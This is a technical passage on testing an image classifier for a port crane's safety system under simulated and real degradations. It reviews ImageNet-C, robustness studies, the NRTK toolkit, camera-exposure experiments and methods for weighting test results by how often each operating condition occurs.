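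This sweep changes only the amount of light. The darkened pictures still have the sun's shadows, whereas floodlights would cast shadows in other places. In low light, auto exposure would also lengthen the exposure beyond 1/1000 of a second, which would add blur from vibration. The port should therefore also vary light and vibration together. Testing six light levels at each of five vibration levels takes 30 runs, which a computer can do overnight.

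### ImageNet-C and mean corruption error

A sweep designed for one quay cannot be used to compare classifiers from different laboratories. For that purpose, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, created ImageNet-C, which became the standard test. They applied 15 corruptions to ImageNet's validation images, each at five severities:

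- **Noise:** Gaussian, shot and impulse noise.
- **Blur:** defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
- **Weather:** snow, frost, fog and brightness.
- **Digital:** contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

The rules discourage training on these corruptions, because the test should measure how a model copes with corruptions it was not trained on. Developers can tune their models on four extra corruptions instead. One of these, spatter, imitates rain or mud on the lens. It is the closest match to spray on the quay, but it does not count towards the score.

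Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's errors by those of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. If E(s, c) is the error rate on corruption c at severity s, the corruption error of model f is

CE_c = [sum over s = 1 to 5 of E_f(s, c)] / [sum over s = 1 to 5 of E_AlexNet(s, c)]

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 corruption errors. Suppose a model's error rates on motion blur are 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70%, which add up to 250 percentage points, and AlexNet's add up to 400. The corruption error is 250 / 400 = 62.5%. The model mislabels 50% of the blurred images on average and AlexNet mislabels 80%, so 62.5% is the ratio of their error rates, not the share of images the model mislabels.

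The paper also lists AlexNet's average errors, so a reader can convert a corruption error back into an error rate. The last column below gives the resulting error rates for ResNet-50, which mislabelled 23.9% of clean images.

| Corruption | AlexNet's average error | ResNet-50's corruption error | ResNet-50's average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 88.6% | 80% | about 71% |
| Motion blur | 78.6% | 78% | about 61% |
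| Fog | 81.9% | 66% | about 54% |
| Brightness | 56.5% | 57% | about 32% |

ResNet-50's mCE was 76.7%, well below AlexNet's 100%. To determine how much of this improvement came from ResNet-50's better accuracy on clean images, Hendrycks and Dietterich subtracted each model's clean error from its error at every severity before dividing. On this relative measure, ResNet-50 averaged 105.0%, which means it lost slightly more accuracy to corruption than AlexNet did. They concluded that robustness had barely changed between the two models.

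However, the relative measure somewhat favours weak classifiers. AlexNet mislabelled 43.5% of clean images, so its error could rise by at most 56.5 percentage points, while ResNet-50's could rise by 76.1. On strong noise, AlexNet was close to that limit.

Later networks improved on both measures. ResNeXt-50 had almost the same clean error as ResNet-50, at 22.9%, but a lower mCE, at 68.2%, and a lower relative score, at 88.6%. A port that compared the two only on clean images would have little reason to prefer either.

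Noise reduction can make a classifier perform worse on degraded images. When Hendrycks and Dietterich ran a noise-reduction program on the images before classifying them, the mCE rose from 76.7% to 82.1%. They suspect that the program also removed fine detail from images that had little noise. If the port turns up the camera's noise reduction to improve its night images, it should repeat the sweeps for mist and blur as well.

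The mCE itself is of limited use to the port. Fog at severity 3 does not correspond to a stated visibility in metres, and each image has essentially one corruption, so combinations such as mist at dusk are missing. The average also weights frost and fog equally, even for a port that never freezes. As Li and colleagues argued when introducing LAION-C, models trained on web images have probably already seen similar corruptions.

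### Foundation models under common perturbations

A vision foundation model turns an image into a list of numbers, called features, which developers can use for many tasks. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested six such models from two families, CLIP and DINOv2, under nine perturbations that also appear in ImageNet-C. OpenAI trained CLIP (2021) on 400 million pairs of images and text, and Meta trained DINOv2 (2023) on 142 million images without labels. Newer models that a port could buy today may perform better.

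The table shows accuracy on ImageNet for the best classifier from each family, averaged over several strengths of each perturbation.

| Perturbation | CLIP | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4% | 86.6% |
| Frosted glass | 59.0% | 82.9% |
| Defocus | 60.1% | 82.2% |
| Frost | 61.4% | 83.6% |
| Elastic stretching | 63.5% | 85.0% |
| JPEG compression | 65.1% | 84.6% |
| Gaussian noise | 66.0% | 85.7% |
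| Fog | 66.0% | 86.1% |
| Brightness | 66.3% | 85.7% |
| Contrast | 67.3% | 86.4% |

The two columns are not a fair comparison of the families, because the CLIP classifier matched images to category names without any labelled examples, while the DINOv2 classifier had an extra layer trained on labelled images.

Defocus raised DINOv2's error rate by about a third, from 13.4% to 17.8%, although its accuracy fell by only 4.4 points. The losses also depend on the task. On Food101, a dataset of food photographs, frost lowered CLIP's accuracy by 12.7 points and DINOv2's by 9.1. Averaging over degradation strengths also hides the worst case, and the port needs to know the strength at which its own classifier fails.

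Perturbations generally changed the features of larger CLIP models more than those of smaller ones, but in the DINOv2 family the larger model's features changed less. Vision transformers were more robust than ResNets of similar size.

Liu and colleagues also proposed a way to measure robustness without labels. They scale every feature list to length 1, so that each image becomes a point on a sphere, and find the smallest ball that contains the points for all altered versions of one image. The ball's radius is 0 if the alterations leave the features unchanged, and 1 in the worst case. Across the nine perturbations, the average radius correlated with the loss of accuracy at 0.89 to 0.94. A port could use the radius to find which conditions disturb a model most before labelling any images.

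A model can have a small radius and still classify poorly. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP solely to make the features of altered and unaltered pictures similar. The radius fell to 0.01, but accuracy fell to 0.16%, close to random guessing among 1,000 categories. When they added a penalty for moving away from the original model's features, the radius was 0.06 and accuracy stayed at 68.0%. The port therefore also needs tests on labelled pictures.

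### NRTK and its list of operational risks

NRTK (2026), the Natural Robustness Toolkit, is free software that simulates conditions a vision system may encounter. The US Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office funded the work, and version 1.0 appeared in April 2026. For some effects it uses pyBSM, a physical model of how a sensor captures light. Testers can enter the focal length, aperture and pixel spacing, and vary them to find where performance drops. Developers recommend it especially for satellite and aerial images, where engineers can test a camera before building it.

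The documentation starts from risks rather than from image effects. In the edition for version 0.23.0, NRTK's *Operational Risk Factors in Computer Vision* lists 20 risks with their causes and effects, and names a simulation function where there is one. Several match conditions on the quay:

| Condition on the quay | Risk in the list | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Crane vibration | High-frequency vibration | Blur from jitter |
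| Lens knocked out of focus | Target out of focus | Defocus |
| Spray | Water droplets on the lens | Droplets |
| Mist | Mist, fog or snow | Haze |
| Camera knocked out of aim | Viewing angle unlike the training data | None listed |
| Camera's night mode | Low-light behaviour | None listed |

A port can adjust the functions' settings to match its own measurements. In the current edition, NRTK's haze function takes a depth map, which records how far each part of the scene is from the camera. This matches real mist, which removes more contrast from distant objects. A fixed camera needs only one map of the empty quay, although a tall stack of containers would change some of the distances.

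Ten of the 20 risks in the older edition have no simulation function. They include clouds, compression faults, the camera's night mode and failures of the video feed. The current edition adds a function for wide-angle lens distortion but still has none for night mode.

In night mode, a camera may switch to black and white or change how it captures the image. A black-and-white image would not show the quayside classifier the colour of a high-visibility jacket, and darkening a colour test image would not reproduce that loss. The port could convert test images to greyscale as a first check, but it would still need real night-mode images from the camera because the switch may also reduce the resolution.

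The missing function for viewing angle is easier to replace. If a camera turns without changing its position, a program can calculate the new picture exactly from the old one, except for a strip at the edge that was outside the old picture. A turn of 0.5°, the port's limit, moves the middle of the picture by about 13 pixels. The program must apply the same calculation to the boundary of the working area, or some of the test labels will be wrong.

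### Rain, snow, noise and darkness on pictures of birds

Many teams write their own simulations, which can be very simple. Sabziyan Varnousfaderani, Shihab and King (2026), in *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Level Classification for Aviation Safety*, trained classifiers to recognise birds near airports, with a separate classifier each for large, medium-sized and small species. They tested these on four simulated conditions:

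- For rain, a program drew thin grey slanted lines, blurred them slightly and blended them into the picture.
- For snow, it did the same with white spots of varying size.
- For sensor noise, it added a random value to each pixel.
- For darkness, it multiplied every pixel value by a number below 1.

| Condition | Large birds | Medium-sized birds | Small birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 97.62% | 96.25% | 92.86% |
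| Rain, 5% | 96.83% | 95.42% | 92.14% |
| Rain, 50% | 59.13% | 59.58% | 60.71% |
| Snow, 50% | 46.83% | 31.67% | 50.71% |
| Noise, standard deviation 0.05 | 94.44% | 95.00% | 88.57% |
| Noise, standard deviation 0.40 | 59.13% | 59.58% | 60.71% |
| Brightness, 30% | above 96% | 94.17% | 88.57% |

The results for the strongest noise are identical to those for the heaviest rain in all three groups. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, and one set of results may have been copied by mistake. The test sets were also small, with 140 to 252 pictures each.

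The sweep shows that light rain and heavy rain have very different effects, which a single test at 5% would have missed. But "50% rain" describes how many lines the program drew and has no stated equivalent in millimetres per hour, so an airport could not use the curve to decide when to stop relying on the camera. The simulation also leaves out drops on the lens, wet surfaces and the loss of contrast in real rain.

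Sabziyan Varnousfaderani and colleagues call their classifiers highly resilient to mild and moderate darkness. Their simulation supports a narrower claim because, like the simple darkening program described earlier, it darkens the noise along with the picture. The brightness scale is also misleading. Most image files store brightness nonlinearly, so if these pictures follow the common sRGB standard, 30% of a pixel value corresponds to only about 7% of the light. On the quay, 7% of 1,000 lux is still 70 lux, which the port counts as dusk.

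### Searching for failures with an image generator

A sweep can reveal weaknesses only to the corruption someone chose to test. Image generators, which create pictures from written descriptions, make it possible to test a classifier on thousands of situations for which nobody has photographs. *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues, 2023) presents PromptAttack, a method that combines an image generator with the combinatorial coverage described earlier.

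One study tested five ImageNet classifiers on pictures of minivans. Each picture's description combined values for five factors: viewpoint, size, colour, weather and background. The values could be combined in 18,720 ways, but 1,230 descriptions were enough to include every combination of values for any three factors. Stable Diffusion generated 16 pictures from each of these descriptions. The study then ranked the descriptions by how strongly a classifier favoured a particular wrong label for the resulting pictures.

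One high-ranking description was of a small orange minivan seen from behind in front of a snowy forest. A vision transformer labelled 300 of 1,000 such pictures "snowplow". Changing only the colour, the background or any other single factor did not cause the error, so a test that varied one factor at a time would have missed it. Metzen and colleagues suggest that snowploughs are more often orange and more often photographed in snow, and that a rear view hides whether the vehicle has a plough.

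In another search, which concerned people, one classifier labelled up to 25% of the generated pictures in some groups "ape", including pictures of older African men with long hair. This gives the port a reason to include skin tone, hair and clothing among its factors, since a classifier that works for most of the crew may still miss some members.

The obvious danger is that the generator draws the wrong thing. If it draws a snowplough when asked for a minivan, the classifier is right and the test is wrong. Metzen and colleagues reduced this risk in several ways:

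- They gave the word "minivan" 1.5 times its normal weight in the description.
- They ranked descriptions by the median score of the 16 pictures, so a few bad pictures had little influence.
- They compared classifiers on the same pictures. One older network labelled 25% of the orange minivans "snowplow", while a newer one, ConvNeXt-B, did so for only 1%. If most of the pictures had really shown snowploughs, the newer network should have said so too.
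- They built classifiers with a known weakness, such as red vans in a forest, and checked that the method ranked the planted weakness near the top of 100 combinations. With 16 or more pictures per combination, it came close to doing so perfectly.

They also selected 16 real photographs matching the description of the orange minivan from a large web collection. The classifiers labelled between 6 and 8 of them "snowplow", which confirms that the weakness is not limited to generated pictures. ConvNeXt-B mislabelled 6 of the photographs, although it had mislabelled only 1% of the generated pictures. Sixteen hand-picked photographs are too few for a reliable error rate, but the difference is large enough to show that a classifier can do well on generated pictures and still fail on real ones.

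These precautions do not rule out all generator errors. Metzen and colleagues acknowledge that only a person, or some other source of correct labels, can reliably tell when most pictures for a description are wrong. The generator may also be unable to draw certain groups of people, and some situations, such as an exact arrangement of containers, are hard to put into words. A newer generator is not necessarily better, since Stable Diffusion 1.5 followed descriptions more faithfully than two later versions in their tests.

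On the quay, the method could find unlisted combinations of listed factors, such as a crouching worker in a dark raincoat beside a blue container, but it would not find welding flashes unless someone added them to the list. Metzen and colleagues contrast their approach with an open-ended search by Wiles and colleagues, which starts from a plain description of the object, groups the failures and describes what they have in common. This search might find a factor nobody named, but it can miss combinations. When Metzen and colleagues asked for 40,000 pictures of "a car", some of 100 combinations of colour, type and background almost never appeared.

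### Whether results on simulated images carry over

The main objection to simulated tests is that a model can do well on them without becoming more robust to real changes. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori et al., 2020) found that robustness to synthetic changes gave little or no robustness to natural shifts between collections of real photographs. If the same is true on the quay, a port that chose the classifier with the best ImageNet-C score could see no benefit in use.

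Hendrycks and colleagues replied in 2021, in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, with a collection of real blurry photographs. Methods that had helped with simulated blur also helped with these. The result supports using simulated blur to choose between training methods, but it does not show that simulated and real blur of the same strength produce the same error rate.

The two findings are compatible, because "natural shift" covers very different changes. A photograph from a new viewpoint or another country may not look like any blurred or noisy picture, so there is little reason to expect robustness to carry over. Real blur, however, changes an image in much the same way as simulated blur. This explanation is consistent with Mintun and colleagues' finding that training helps most with corruptions that resemble the training images.

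The port can therefore put some trust in a defocus sweep to predict the effect of a loose lens, but much less in its droplet sweep until it has compared the rendered drops with real ones. A good score on either sweep is almost no evidence that the classifier will cope with foam on the quay. Bad results deserve more weight than good ones, because if the classifier already misses people in a simulation that leaves out glare and dried salt, the port has no reason to expect better on a real wet night.

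## Testing with real cameras

The port has to photograph real drops to find out whether its rendered ones resemble them. In a physical test, staff create a condition in front of the camera and run the classifier on the resulting pictures.

Image editing starts from pixel values that a camera has already recorded. If a floodlight overexposes a patch of wet concrete so much that every pixel there has the highest possible value, software can darken the patch to an even grey, but it can't restore the legs of someone standing in it. A physical test includes such losses because the camera photographs the scene under the actual lighting.

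A real camera also reacts to the condition. When staff dim the lamps, auto exposure may lengthen the exposure, open the lens and raise the gain all at once, and the image processor may smooth away more detail along with the noise. The lens adds other effects, such as softer corners at a wide opening or reflections between the lens and the housing window. The test includes these effects without anyone having to list them, whereas a program that darkens a picture includes only the ones the programmer adds.

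### Photographs of a screen

Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, measured how much the camera's settings matter. They showed 2,000 ImageNet pictures from 200 categories on a large screen in a blacked-out room. A computer controlled the camera and two ceiling lamps, which were either on or off. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES, contains 202,000 photographs:

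- For 1,000 pictures set aside for training and tuning, the camera used 64 manual combinations of gain, exposure time and lens opening.
- For the 1,000 test pictures, it used 27 other combinations, with exposures from 1/1000 to 1/4 of a second.
- It also took five photographs of every picture with auto exposure in each lighting state.

The table shows the accuracy of four classifiers on the test pictures.

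| Classifier | Original pictures | Auto exposure | Average of manual settings | Best manual setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3% | 32.2% | 50.2% | 80.1% |
| ResNet-50 with strong augmentation and more training data | 87.0% | 53.3% | 61.4% | 84.0% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.1% | 51.4% | 58.1% | 83.8% |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7% | 84.3% | 79.6% | 94.2% |

ResNet-50 mislabelled about 14% of the original pictures and 68% of the auto-exposure photographs. DINOv2-g, which has about 40 times as many parameters, did much better, but its error rate still nearly tripled, from 5.3% to 15.7%. The best exposure setting recovered most of the lost accuracy for both models. Identifying that setting required the correct labels, so the last column shows the most that exposure control could achieve.

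Baek and colleagues point out that auto exposure is designed to produce pictures that look good to people. Some of the photographs that worked best for the classifiers were so bright that people had trouble making out the subject. But auto exposure compensated well for the lamps. Switching them on or off changed accuracy by 2.4 to 4.4 percentage points under auto exposure, and by up to 18.2 points with a fixed manual setting. A port that chooses a fixed exposure during the day could therefore lose more accuracy at dusk than it gains at noon.

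The best settings in this experiment would not necessarily suit a quay, because nothing in the room moved. An exposure of 1/4 of a second caused no blur there, but on the quay a person walking across the view would move about 14 pixels in that time, and the crane's vibration would add its full blur. Baek and colleagues also note that a flat, glowing screen does not interact with lamplight as real objects do.

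### Training on real photographs

The same study tested whether digital augmentation prepares a classifier for a real camera. The researchers fine-tuned ResNet-50 on ImageNet pictures with different kinds of augmentation. In some runs they replaced half the training pictures with photographs from the 1,000 pictures set aside for training, leaving out any too distorted to recognise. All runs included cropping, resizing and flipping.

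| Additional training | Original pictures | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.8% | 51.0% | 49.6% |
| Simple colour changes | 85.8% | 51.7% | 50.4% |
| Colour changes, DeepAugment and AugMix | 85.5% | 57.4% | 49.1% |
| Real photographs | 86.0% | 51.8% | 55.8% |
| Real photographs and all digital changes | 84.0% | 57.9% | 53.7% |

Adding DeepAugment and AugMix raised accuracy on the simulated corruptions of ImageNet-C by 5.7 points but lowered it slightly on the real test photographs. Training on real photographs raised accuracy on the test photographs by 6.2 points. Combining real training photographs with DeepAugment and AugMix gave the best ImageNet-C score, but it lowered accuracy on the original pictures by 1.8 points and did worse on the real test photographs than training without DeepAugment and AugMix.

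The gain from real photographs may be specific to this set-up, because the training and test photographs came from the same camera, screen and room. This matters less for a port that trains and uses its classifier with one fixed camera. If the port later switches to a different camera model, it should repeat the test to check that the gain remains.

Digital augmentation may still help with real cameras. In the earlier table, the ResNet-50 with strong augmentation scored 53.3% under auto exposure, against 32.2% for the ordinary version. It had also learned from a larger collection, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from augmentation. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) found a fairly strong correlation, 0.78 to 0.86, between models' accuracy on simulated corruptions and on real images from adverse conditions. A port can reasonably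 use simulated scores to shortlist classifiers, but it needs to test them on its own photographs to choose between them.

### Letting the classifier choose the exposure

If auto exposure suits people better than classifiers, the classifier could help choose the camera's settings. Baek, Han and colleagues (2025) propose a method for this, Lens, in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*. The camera photographs the scene at several settings, the classifier scores each photograph, and Lens keeps the one with the highest score for any class. The method needs no labels and leaves the classifier unchanged.

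To test Lens on objects that reflect light, the team printed the 1,000 test pictures on A4 plastic sheets. They photographed each sheet from 28 centimetres away under six combinations of lamp brightness and direction, using 27 manual settings and five auto-exposure shots for each combination. The resulting 192,000 photographs make up ImageNet-ES-Diverse. The table gives average accuracy over 12 model configurations on both datasets.

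| Exposure | Pictures on a screen | Printed pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Auto exposure | 59.8% | 34.2% |
| Random manual setting | 65.6% | 21.4% |
| One fixed setting, chosen with hindsight | 73.4% | 58.3% |
| Lens | 85.6% | 59.8% |
| Best setting for each picture and model, chosen with hindsight | 95.4% | 77.3% |

Taking all 27 photographs requires 2.41 seconds, during which a person walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 3.6 metres. A faster version of Lens takes the 18 quickest photographs in 0.16 seconds. With a small classifier, ResNet-18, it was about as accurate as the full version on the screen, but on the prints accuracy fell from 34.6% to 25.1%. Using only the six quickest settings gave 71.2% accuracy on the screen and 2.1% on the prints, because short exposures worked for a glowing screen but left the prints too dark. Like the prints, people and containers on a quay do not glow,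 so the port should give more weight to the results on prints.

A second risk is that Lens may choose the wrong photograph. Suppose a person is not visible in an overexposed picture, which scores 0.99 for "clear", while a better exposure of the same moment scores 0.90 for "occupied". Lens would keep the first picture, and the crane could lower its load. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that overconfident scores can cause the method to choose wrongly. On the quay, a safer rule would be to stop the crane if any exposure scores above the threshold for "occupied", although this would cause more unnecessary stops.

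The method in *Measurement Plasticity* (Im, Lee and colleagues, 2026) combines several exposures instead of keeping only one. It selects the photographs whose internal features most resemble those of ordinary pictures, makes digital variants of them, discards the least certain predictions and takes a vote among the rest. With a CLIP model, it reached 87.85% accuracy on the screen photographs and 67.28% on the prints.

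Under auto exposure, the best method that adapts after capture reached 58.17% and 41.70%. Digitally changing brightness and colour generally made these methods worse, which supports the argument that editing cannot replace light the camera did not record. Most of the advantage came from taking several exposures, since CLIP with Lens alone scored 82.45% and 61.13%. Im and colleagues recommend their method for static scenes, such as fixed surveillance. A quay with moving people fits that description only if the exposures are taken in very quick succession.

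### Repeating the Lens test in four new set-ups

Yuan and colleagues took the photographs mentioned earlier to check whether the advantage of Lens holds when another team does the photography. They photographed prints of 20 of the 1,000 pictures in the Lens test. They kept the manual settings but used a different camera and lamp, and varied the print size and zoom to create four set-ups. They compared average accuracy on these photographs with average accuracy on the released photographs of the same 20 pictures.

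| Photographs | Auto exposure | Lens | Best setting with hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released dataset | 28.4% | 49.0% | 74.6% |
| Small print | 53.9% | 52.3% | 79.2% |
| Small print, zoomed in | 60.9% | 59.5% | 81.3% |
| Large print | 86.3% | 85.1% | 94.7% |
| Large print, zoomed in | 87.6% | 87.0% | 95.8% |

On average across classifiers, Lens led by more than 20 points on the released photographs but trailed slightly in all four new set-ups. ResNet-50, however, did better with Lens in three of the four new set-ups, while DINOv2-g did worse in all four.

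The team also photographed four scale models (a dog, two cars and a frog) under three kinds of lighting. Auto exposure averaged 62.5% and Lens 51.4%. The test covered only 12 combinations of object and lighting, so it is at most supporting evidence for the other results.

The replication undermines the claim that Lens generally beats auto exposure by a wide margin. The chance selection of the 20 pictures cannot explain the reversal, because Lens still leads on the released photographs, which show the same pictures. But the new gaps of 0.6 to 1.6 points are far too small for a study of this size to show that auto exposure is better. Exposure still matters, since the best setting beat auto exposure by 8 to 25 points in the new set-ups. The team did not repeat the experiment with the screen, so the 2024 results stand, although they also come from a single set-up. The voting method of Im and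 colleagues relies on the same two datasets, and nobody has yet shown that it keeps its advantage in a different set-up.

Yuan and colleagues could not determine why the results differ, partly because the original printing procedure is not fully public. They suggest that print quality, lighting, cameras and metering (how the camera measures brightness) may have differed. The auto-exposure photographs in the released dataset often look dark. If a camera meters the whole frame, a large white background may cause the small printed image in the middle to come out too dark. A floodlight or low sun in the frame could have the same effect on a quay. Many industrial cameras let staff limit metering to part of the picture, and the port should choose the working area.

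Print size had a larger effect than the choice between Lens and auto exposure. Enlarging the print raised auto-exposure accuracy from 53.9% to 86.3%. A port that tests its classifier on a dummy 10 metres away could therefore get excellent results that would not hold at the camera's real distance of 40 metres.

### A test plan for the quay

The port should test a spare camera with the same lens, housing, software and settings as the installed one. Staff need a space at least 40 metres long and a dummy in the crew's own working clothes. They mark about 50 positions for the dummy, including some partly behind a container, and photograph each position with and without it. They do this before each condition, during it and afterwards. If the last set of pictures is worse than the first, the condition has done lasting damage. (All figures for the port in this section are invented.)

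Staff should save the exposure time, gain and aperture that the camera set for each picture. Otherwise they will not be able to tell whether a poor picture came from the darkness or from how the camera adjusted to it.

**Dimming.** Many LED lamps dim by switching on and off quickly. A short exposure may fall in an "off" phase, and a rolling shutter can turn the flicker into stripes. Instead of dimming the lamps, it is better to switch some of them off or cover them with grey filters. For a first test by day, staff can fit the lens with a grey filter that passes 1% of the light, so a scene at 1,000 lux reaches the sensor as if it were at 10 lux. The noise and auto exposure will be real, but the shadows will still be those of daylight.

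To reproduce the effect of the crane's vibration, the test rig has to turn the camera. A shaker table usually moves in a straight line, which hardly shifts the picture of an object 40 metres away, so a camera bolted flat to the table could shake violently and still take sharp pictures. The table can instead move the end of a lever with the camera fixed at its pivot. Moving the end of a half-metre lever 0.44 millimetres to each side turns the camera by 0.05° each way. Staff should first record the vibration on the crane with a gyroscope, then check that the camera on the rig turns as far and as fast. They need many frames at each setting because the blur varies from frame to frame.

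**Humidity.** A humidity chamber can hold the camera at 30 °C and 90% relative humidity for several hours. The dew point is then about 28 °C, so any part of the window colder than that will fog. Staff cool the window while the camera runs and measure how many minutes it takes before the dummy is visible in the images again, both with the heater off and with it on. Repeating the cycle for several days shows whether moisture gets past the seals.

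Mist needs a separate test because its effect depends on distance. A three-metre tunnel of artificial fog in front of the camera, with visibility of about 7.5 metres, can remove as much contrast as 40 metres of mist with visibility of 100 metres. The tunnel does not reproduce the glow around distant floodlights.

**Spray.** Staff should spray real sea water on the window, let it dry and repeat this several times, taking pictures when the glass is wet, half dry, dry and freshly washed. In 2021 the US motoring organisation AAA isolated the effect of water on the glass by mounting a nozzle above a car's windscreen. The spray covered the glass but, according to Automotive Testing Technology International, did not reach the road or the tyres. AAA's *Rained Out* reports that cars with automatic emergency braking that approached a stopped vehicle at 35 mph hit it in 33% of runs. A mixture of insects,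 dirt and water stamped on the windscreen had no overall effect on performance. The port should therefore test water and dirt separately, since a good result with one does not guarantee a good result with the other.

**A knock.** Staff can measure how far a knock turns the camera by swinging a two-kilogram weight into the bracket from a height of half a metre, which delivers about 10 joules, and measuring how far fixed landmarks shift in the image. They can test how much misalignment the classifier tolerates by turning the camera by 0.1°, 0.25°, 0.5° and 1° on an adjustable mount. The knock should come last in the series because it may damage the camera.

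These five tests form ten pairs. The port should start with those in which, as explained earlier, one condition makes the other worse: dim light with vibration, dim light with spray, dim light with a knock, and a knock followed by humidity. It should also include mist in dim light. Spray on a camera that has turned slightly can wait, because there is little reason to expect either fault to worsen the other.

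Simulation can help staff decide which scenes to photograph. In *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took pictures that a classifier labelled correctly, applied nine simulated corruptions at two severities, and averaged each picture's scores for the correct label. They then tested the classifier on real photographs of the same pictures from ImageNet-ES and ImageNet-ES-Diverse. Across 44 classifiers, the 20% of pictures with the lowest averages accounted for 67% of the failures on mildly degraded screen photographs and 45% on mildly degraded prints. The 20% with the lowest scores before any corruption was applied accounted for 58% and 36%.

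The port could rank its arrangements of people and containers in this way and stage the riskiest first. Because these scenes are deliberately difficult, their error rate will be higher than the average in use. To estimate that average, the port needs a randomly chosen set of images, and the size of the set determines how precise the estimate can be.

Staff can also use the physical results to correct the simulation. If the earlier sweep predicted that the classifier would find 99.2% of people at 20 lux and it finds clearly fewer in real pictures, they should look for an effect missing from the program, such as the longer exposure. They can then use the corrected program for many scenes that would take too long to stage.

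### What a housing test certifies

Suppliers often describe an outdoor camera by its IP rating, a code from the international standard IEC 60529. The first digit indicates protection against solid objects and dust, and the second indicates protection against water. An IP66 housing keeps out dust and withstands powerful water jets. A second digit of 7 means the housing withstands temporary immersion, usually half an hour under up to one metre of water. A housing that passes only the immersion test may still leak under a strong jet, so a 7 does not imply the protection of a 6.

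The laboratory tests a new housing with fresh water for a limited time. The rating does not cover corrosion, condensation or the ageing of seals. The water test may allow a little water inside if it does not harm the equipment. A few drops may be harmless in most equipment, but in a camera they can fog the window from the inside.

An IK rating describes how hard a blow the housing withstands, up to 20 joules for IK10, and separate tests cover vibration and salt mist. These tests normally establish whether the equipment survives and still works, but a camera can pass all of them and deliver useless pictures. Its window may be covered in drops while the inside stays dry. A blow may turn the camera by 1° without breaking the housing. During a vibration test, the camera may keep sending pictures that are too blurred to show a head above a container.

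The port still needs these certificates, because a broken camera delivers no pictures. It should also ask the supplier to keep the camera running during the tests and hand over the images, so that staff can run the classifier on them.

### Testing the whole system

Even good images and correct labels do not guarantee that a machine will stop in time. Track tests of cars also cover the steps after classification, including braking. *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation, reports tests of automatic braking for pedestrians at night. According to Safety+Health, three car models from 2023 drove at 25 mph towards a dummy that crossed the track in various kinds of clothing. The crossing was either unlit or lit to 10 lux or 20 lux, the latter being the level that US authorities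 recommend.

Zino's *High-Visibility Clothing Thwarts Crash Avoidance Systems* reports that the Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%, while the Subaru Forester avoided a collision in all but one. The Honda and the Mazda did not slow down at all when the dummy wore reflective clothing. They may have failed to detect the dummy, or detected it and not responded, but weak brakes cannot explain why they didn't slow down. The collision rates depend on sensors, software and brakes together, so they are not error rates of an image classifier.

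Results for particular models also go out of date quickly. AASHTO Journal's *AAA: Pedestrian Safety Systems for Vehicles Improving* reports that the cars AAA tested at night avoided none of the collisions in 2019 and 60% in 2025. In the 2025 test, the effects of high-visibility clothing ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection.

The port can run a similar test with the crane, a dummy and a soft load. Suppose the camera takes one picture per second, the computer needs 0.2 seconds to label it, and the hoist takes 0.8 seconds to stop. If a person steps into the area just after a picture, a load descending at 0.5 metres per second could travel up to a metre before it stops, even if the classifier makes no mistake. (The true distance would be a little shorter, because the load slows down while the hoist brakes.)

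The dummy should wear the crew's reflective jackets in some runs and dark rain gear in others. Reflective strips send light back towards its source, so they look much brighter to a camera mounted beside a lamp than to one mounted away from it. The port should repeat the night runs whenever it moves a floodlight.

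## What test results say about reliability in use

Tests under separate conditions give the port a separate error rate for each one. To estimate how often the classifier will be wrong in use, the port also needs the operational profile, which is how often each condition occurs. If w_c is the share of images in use that come from condition c, and e_c is the error rate in that condition, then

overall error = sum over all conditions of w_c × e_c

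Here is an example with two conditions (all figures for the port in this section are invented):

| Condition | Share of use | Error rate | Errors in 100,000 images | Images in a random test set of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99% | 0.2% | 198 | 990 |
| Wet night | 1% | 30% | 300 | 10 |
| Both | 100% | about 0.5% | 498 | 1,000 |

Wet nights make up 1% of operating time but account for about 60% of the classifier's errors. A random test set of 1,000 images contains only about ten taken on wet nights. If the classifier mislabels three of those ten, the 95% confidence interval for its error rate on wet nights runs from about 7% to 65%.

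The port would learn more from testing 500 ordinary images and 500 from wet nights. That would narrow the interval for wet nights to about 26% to 34% and leave the overall estimate about as precise as before. To estimate the overall error rate, staff would need to weight the two results by their shares of use. An unweighted average would give about 15%, which is 30 times too high.

The share of use in each condition is easy to measure, because a light meter and a rain sensor can log conditions all year without anyone labelling images. But the shares vary from year to year. If wet nights make up 0.5% of use, the overall error is 0.35%, and if they make up 2%, it is 0.8%. A winter timetable that raised their share to 5% would raise the overall error to 1.7% with the same classifier. The port should calculate the rate of false "clear" labels separately, using the share of images in each condition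 that show a person.

*Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) applies the same idea on a much finer scale. It divides the space of possible inputs into small cells and estimates, for each cell, how reliably the classifier gives the correct label and how often inputs in use fall there. It combines these estimates into a probability of misclassification per input, with a confidence level. Weaknesses found in robustness tests therefore count in proportion to how often the affected inputs occur in use.

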